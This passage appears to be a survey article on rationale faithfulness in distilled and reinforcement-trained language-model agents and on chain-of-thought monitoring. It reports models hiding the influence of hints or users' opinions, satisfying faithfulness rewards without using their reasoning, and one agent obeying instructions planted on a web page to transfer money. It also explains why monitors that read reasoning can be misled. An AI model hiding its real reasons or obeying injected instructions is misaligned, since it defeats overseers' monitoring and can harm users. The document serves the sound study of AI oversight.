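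In the refund data, the price alone predicts every action, so the student can ignore its rationales. To prevent this, a developer could have the teacher explain why the shop refused to refund the 12-day-old lamp. The teacher might write, "The order is 12 days old and the limit is 10 days, so I refuse." The student learns to refuse after this sentence and to approve after the original rationale. Because the price is $35 both times, it no longer predicts the action. If both versions are equally common, a student that ignores the rationale can do no better than guess.

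The student can still take shortcuts. Wang and colleagues put a keyword in front of each example to mark it as factual or counterfactual. With only two possible answers, the student can give its usual answer after one keyword and the opposite answer after the other, without reading the rationale. It can also copy the decision from a conclusion such as "so I refuse" and ignore the dates. Removing that conclusion from the altered rationales would make the student work out the action from the dates.

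Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness with another model, a simulator, that predicts the student's answer â from the question alone or from the question and the rationale:

LAS = accuracy(x, r → â) − accuracy(x → â)

If the simulator predicts the student's answer correctly 60% of the time without the rationale and 90% with it, the score is 30 points. But a student that decides by price and then writes "so I approve" would also score well. The score measures how much the rationale reveals about the answer, not whether the student used the rationale to reach it.

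The students had 3 billion parameters and answered four sets of questions about facts and everyday knowledge. Rationales from the new decoding method generally raised the faithfulness score, and counterfactual training raised it further. Accuracy stayed about the same. Larger students were more accurate but less faithful, probably because they could answer more questions without a rationale.

A more direct test replaced half of the tokens in each rationale before the student answered. On CommonsenseQA, this lowered the accuracy of a student trained on human-written rationales by only 1.1 points, so its answers depended little on the rationales. Students trained with SCOTT lost more accuracy when their rationales were damaged and gained more when they received better ones. These changes are stronger evidence that a student's answers depend on its rationales than the simulator's score is.

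### Three aims that share a name

Later methods pursue different aims, although researchers often call all of them faithfulness. The table shows what each would achieve for an agent that approves refunds because customers are polite:

| Aim of the training | Result if it works |
|---|---|
| The rationale supports the action | The agent gives a sound case for approval, but may still act on politeness |
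| The action depends on the rationale | The agent does what its rationale implies, even if the rationale is wrong |
| The rationale reports the real influence | The agent writes that politeness affected its decision, but may go on approving for that reason |

### Selecting rationales that support the action

Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, trained students on two tasks. In one, the student writes a correct rationale, the words "the rationale is right", and the answer. In the other, it reads an erroneous rationale with the words "the rationale is wrong" and writes a correct one. Examples of the first task count for more if the student already finds both the rationale and the answer probable. With Lᵣ and Lₐ as the rationale and answer losses, an example's weight is proportional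 to

exp(−(Lᵣ + Lₐ + |Lᵣ − Lₐ|) / τ)

The sum in brackets equals twice the larger loss, so one high loss is enough to reduce the weight. Suppose two refund records both have a rationale loss of 1, but their action losses are 0.2 and 3. With τ = 5, as in the main experiment, the sums are 2 and 6, and the first record counts 2.2 times as much. This helps to remove rationales that don't lead to the action. But the action loss is also low when the student can predict the approval from the price, so a high weight does not prove that the rationale helped.

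The table compares students with 7 billion parameters that learned from GPT-3.5. The last two columns show how often a judging model said that the student's answer could be derived from its rationale. All figures are percentages:

| Training | Accuracy, familiar tasks | Accuracy, average of five test sets | Supported, GPT-3.5 as judge | Supported, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 58.5 | 44.3 | 80.5 | 67.9 |
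| SCOTT | 43.1 | 31.6 | – | – |
| Xie and colleagues' method | 69.8 | 52.9 | 83.8 | 78.5 |

In one typical improvement, the students were asked whether a fuchsia dog leash was turquoise. The ordinary student wrote that it was fuchsia but answered yes, while the new student answered no. SCOTT's low accuracy contradicts the original finding that it reduces accuracy only slightly, but the tasks and students were different. Xie and colleagues also found that their student could almost never check its own rationales as it worked.

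Methods for agents apply similar filters. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) uses a model to grade explanations of how useful an action will be. The explanation must follow from the history, refer to the specific file, query or tool, and not be "a forced justification" or a sentence that would fit many other actions.

*LeAct* (2026) starts from experts that supply actions without reasons, such as programs that solve games. It treats the rationale as a hidden variable and trains the student to raise the probability of the expert's action, averaged over the rationales the student might write. Here too, a rationale earns credit for leading to the expert's action, so one that ends with "so I approve" can score well even if it gives no good reason for approving.

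### Making the action depend on the rationale

A developer can also directly reward a model when its decisions depend on its reasoning. Mendi and Bent (2026) tried this in *Why2Speak* with Qwen3-8B acting as an assistant that decides whether to speak up in a group conversation. A correct decision earned a reward of 1, or 1.3 if the model would have decided differently with its reasoning cut short. The bonus did not make decisions depend more on the reasoning.

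A control experiment suggests why. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more of them. Much of the decisions' apparent dependence on the reasoning was on whether it looked normal, so the model could earn the bonus without using the content. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning did bring decisions closer to the original ones, so the content had a modest effect.

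Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, changed how reinforcement learning updates a model. One of their methods lets only the reasoning tokens directly change the parameters. Another stops the answer from drawing directly on the question during the update. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to follow the guess without mentioning it. With the new methods, the model mentioned the guess much more often, and its answers became more sensitive to changes in the reasoning relative to changes in the prompt.

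Jia and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without hints and tested it on problems that included wrong hints. It followed the hints about as often as an ordinarily trained model did, but when it followed them, its reasoning reflected them about 90% of the time.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that carries information about the output. The model writes n rationales for the same situation x. Leaving out an adjustment for length, the reward for rationale rᵢ and action aᵢ is

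log p(aᵢ | x, rᵢ) − log[(1/n) Σₖ p(aᵢ | x, rₖ)]

Suppose a refund agent writes four rationales, and its probability of approving the refund is 90% after each of the first two and 30% after each of the others. The average is 60%, so approving after the first rationale gives a reward of log(0.9 / 0.6) = 0.41. An agent that decides by price has a 90% probability of approving after all four, so its reward is zero. Anwar and colleagues also penalise changes in how the model acts after a given rationale, which discourages it from giving words a private meaning.

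They tested the method on a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. Another model read part of its reasoning and predicted whether the response to a harmful request would be safe. Averaged over safe and unsafe responses, the predictor's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on one benchmark and by about 5 points on two others. The improvement came from better agreement between the reasoning and the response, since the distilled model less often wrote a plan to comply and then did not follow it. The reasoning did not influence the response more than before on these benchmarks.

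Making an agent's actions depend more strongly on its rationale is not always desirable. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested household agents on 400 pairs of actions, inserting a plausible rationale for the wrong action in each pair. The original model followed this rationale in 81.75% of cases, and the trained model in 28.25%. Removing the trained model's own reasoning lowered its accuracy from 86.5% to 80.75%, so it still used that reasoning. SCOTT's altered examples can teach an agent to follow a rationale even when the evidence in its history contradicts it, so a developer should alter that evidence as well.

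### Making the rationale report the real influence

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train a model to state what its answers rely on, without restricting what it can rely on. They add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion, and record the model's answers with and without it. A simulator reads the model's reasoning and predicts the model's answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning until the simulator predicts correctly. Training makes the successful version more probable and the original less probable.

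After training, a model that had been deferring to a user wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." Similarly, a refund agent would report that the customer's tone had influenced it. The supervisor would learn about the problem but would still have to correct it.

Hase and Potts score a monitor by the geometric mean of two shares: the influenced answers it detects and the uninfluenced answers it correctly identifies. On types of cue absent from training, the method raised the score from 35% to 61% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 35% to 70% for a 235-billion-parameter model. On cues that argue against an answer, the larger model's score rose only from 53% to 57%. With more varied changes to the questions, the simulator's accuracy improved by about 2 points at most. An agent trained to report one kind of influence may therefore not report others.

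### What a model judge can establish

Many of these methods use a language model to judge rationales. Mittal and Arike (2026) showed in *C2-Faith* that such judges make mistakes even about logic. They took 450 mathematics solutions that people had checked step by step and replaced one step in each with an illogical one. Three models from 2025 rejected 83% to 95% of the illogical steps, but also 10% to 30% of the sound ones. When judging whole solutions, the models found errors in 40% to 55% of those that had none. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the models still gave the reasoning about 3 out of 4 for completeness.

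False alarms matter most when faults are rare. The best of the three judges catches 92% of illogical steps and wrongly rejects 10.4% of the others. If 5% of an agent's steps are illogical, only 32% of the steps this judge rejects will be illogical.

Judge models also differ in how reliably they detect reasoning that acknowledges a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* checked two models' judgments against human labels. Of the cases each model marked as acknowledging a hint, 80% were correct for GPT-4o and 36% for gpt-oss-20b.

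If two refund agents write the same sentences and take the same actions for different reasons, no reader can tell them apart, even if newer judges make fewer mistakes. Jia and colleagues say that whether a model needed its reasoning "cannot be read off transcripts alone".

Agreement between judges doesn't show that a model acted on its reasons either. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) defines faithfulness as agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and reports that different judges gave similar labels. This suggests that the judges recognise coherence consistently. The judge that selected the web trajectories in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* read the agent's reasoning, but none of its questions covered whether the agent had acted on its reasons.

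### The case for reading an agent's reasons

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should read models' reasoning as one safety measure among several. An automated monitor can flag a suspicious plan before the agent acts, so software can block the action or a person can review it.

They expect the reasoning to be informative because a model has to write down intermediate results on sufficiently hard tasks, and because models tend to write down their intentions even when they don't have to. In one case, an agent that had obeyed instructions planted on a web page wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

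Small agents may need to write out their reasoning sooner than large ones. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter agent on files that had been locked or unlocked after the agent first read their status. Without reasoning, the agent moved a locked file in 17 cases and an unlocked one in 4. When it reasoned first, it moved a locked file in 4 cases and an unlocked one in 37. When the researchers supplied different reasoning, the agent's action tended to follow the supplied reasoning.

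Mendi and Bent similarly found that, without reasoning, their untrained assistant interrupted at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with reasoning. Its decision was barely detectable in its internal representation before it reasoned, but very clear afterwards. In both studies, a supervisor who read the reasoning would have seen part of how the model reached its decision.

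### The case for caution

Korbak and colleagues' argument applies best to models that learned to reason through rewards for correct results, with nobody correcting the reasoning itself. They warn that training the reasoning directly, for example to follow a certain style, may make it a less faithful account of the model's decisions. Distillation also trains the reasoning directly, because the small model learns to reproduce every token of the rationale.

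A comparison by Jia and colleagues fits this concern. When a hint had changed the model's answer, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 54.3% of the time, compared with 89.4% for Qwen3-8B. The two models differ in many other ways, so distillation may not be the cause of the gap.

Training can also make the rationale less necessary. Liu and colleagues found that as their agents trained on reasoning and actions, they increasingly chose the same actions with and without reasoning. An agent that can already choose the right action may produce a rationale without relying on it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models on sentiment and school mathematics. By its measure, fewer than 18% of the general-purpose models' reasoning steps were necessary for the answer. Both tasks are easy for such models, so the figure may be higher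 on harder tasks.

Agents also sometimes act without the evidence that should justify the action, as *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found when it withheld decisive evidence from tool-using agents. The agents reacted more to a contradictory claim by the requester than to missing evidence. A refund agent might similarly pay when the database returns no purchase date, and hesitate only when the customer mentions a date that conflicts with the one on record.

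Requiring reasons can also make decisions worse. Mendi and Bent's most accurate assistant was trained on decisions alone and gave no reasons. It missed 7.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, while the assistant that reasoned missed 57.9%. It interrupted wrongly only slightly more often than the assistant that reasoned. A developer may have to choose between an agent whose reasons a supervisor can read and one that makes fewer mistakes.

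### Imitated safety language

A distilled student copies its teacher's style as well as its arguments. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B reconsidered a step while solving chemistry problems. Before training, it did so in every solution, at a rate of 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens. The larger model Kimi K3 wrote the training texts after seeing the correct results, and it reconsidered a step only 0.23 times per 1,000 tokens. The trained student adopted this confident style, and its rate fell to 0.27.

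The same can happen with careful language. If every training record contains "I must verify the customer before I issue a refund", the student will write it because it is part of the format. An agent that issues refunds before verifying anyone would write it just as often.

How much a sentence reveals about an agent depends on how much more often one kind of agent writes it than another. Suppose a supervisor thinks an agent is equally likely to decide by date or by price. If agents that decide by date cite the 30-day limit in 98% of cases, and agents that decide by price cite it in 95%, reading that citation raises the probability that the agent decides by date from 50% to only 50.8%. If agents that decide by price write "The lamp was cheap, so I approve" in 5% of cases, and agents that decide by date write it in 0.1%, reading it raises the probability that the agent decides by price from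 50% to 98%.

A supervisor can therefore treat a bad reason as strong grounds to investigate, but should conclude little from a good one. Korbak and colleagues make the same point about tasks that don't require written reasoning, where monitoring "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety". *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that such monitoring needs significant technical advances before it can support a robust argument that a system is safe.

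### Checks before relying on the reasons

A developer can learn more by testing the agent than by reading further rationales. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a particularly useful test. The developer changes the factor that the rationale called decisive and sees whether the behaviour changes as the rationale implies. The table lists this and other checks for the refund agent:

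| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the facts in the rationale with the database | Whether the rationale is accurate | Whether the agent used those facts |
| Compare the stated decision with the tool call | Whether the agent does what it announces | Whether the stated reasons led to the decision |
| Look for the verification call after "I must verify the customer" | Whether careful language comes with careful action | Whether the agent would be careful in unfamiliar cases |
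| Change the purchase date from 12 to 45 days ago | Whether the decision responds to the stated reason | Whether that influence passes through the written rationale |
| Change the price or the customer's tone | Whether something unstated affects the decision | Influences that the developer did not think of |
| Withhold the refund rules | Whether the agent pays without the evidence it needs | Which evidence it uses when everything is available |
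| Edit the rationale, and separately replace it with filler of the same length | Whether the content matters, beyond the presence of text | Whether the rationale mentions every influence |
| Have a model judge the rationales, and people recheck a sample | Contradictions and missing steps, with a known error rate | Whether a coherent reason was the real one |

Tests that change the case need many repetitions. If a developer changes only the price in 300 cases and the decision never changes, the price probably affects fewer than 1% of similar decisions, at 95% confidence. With only 30 cases, the limit is about 10%. These limits hold only for the kinds of case tested. Further training can invalidate them, so a developer who retrains the agent on new rationales has to run the tests again, even if the new rationales read like the old ones.
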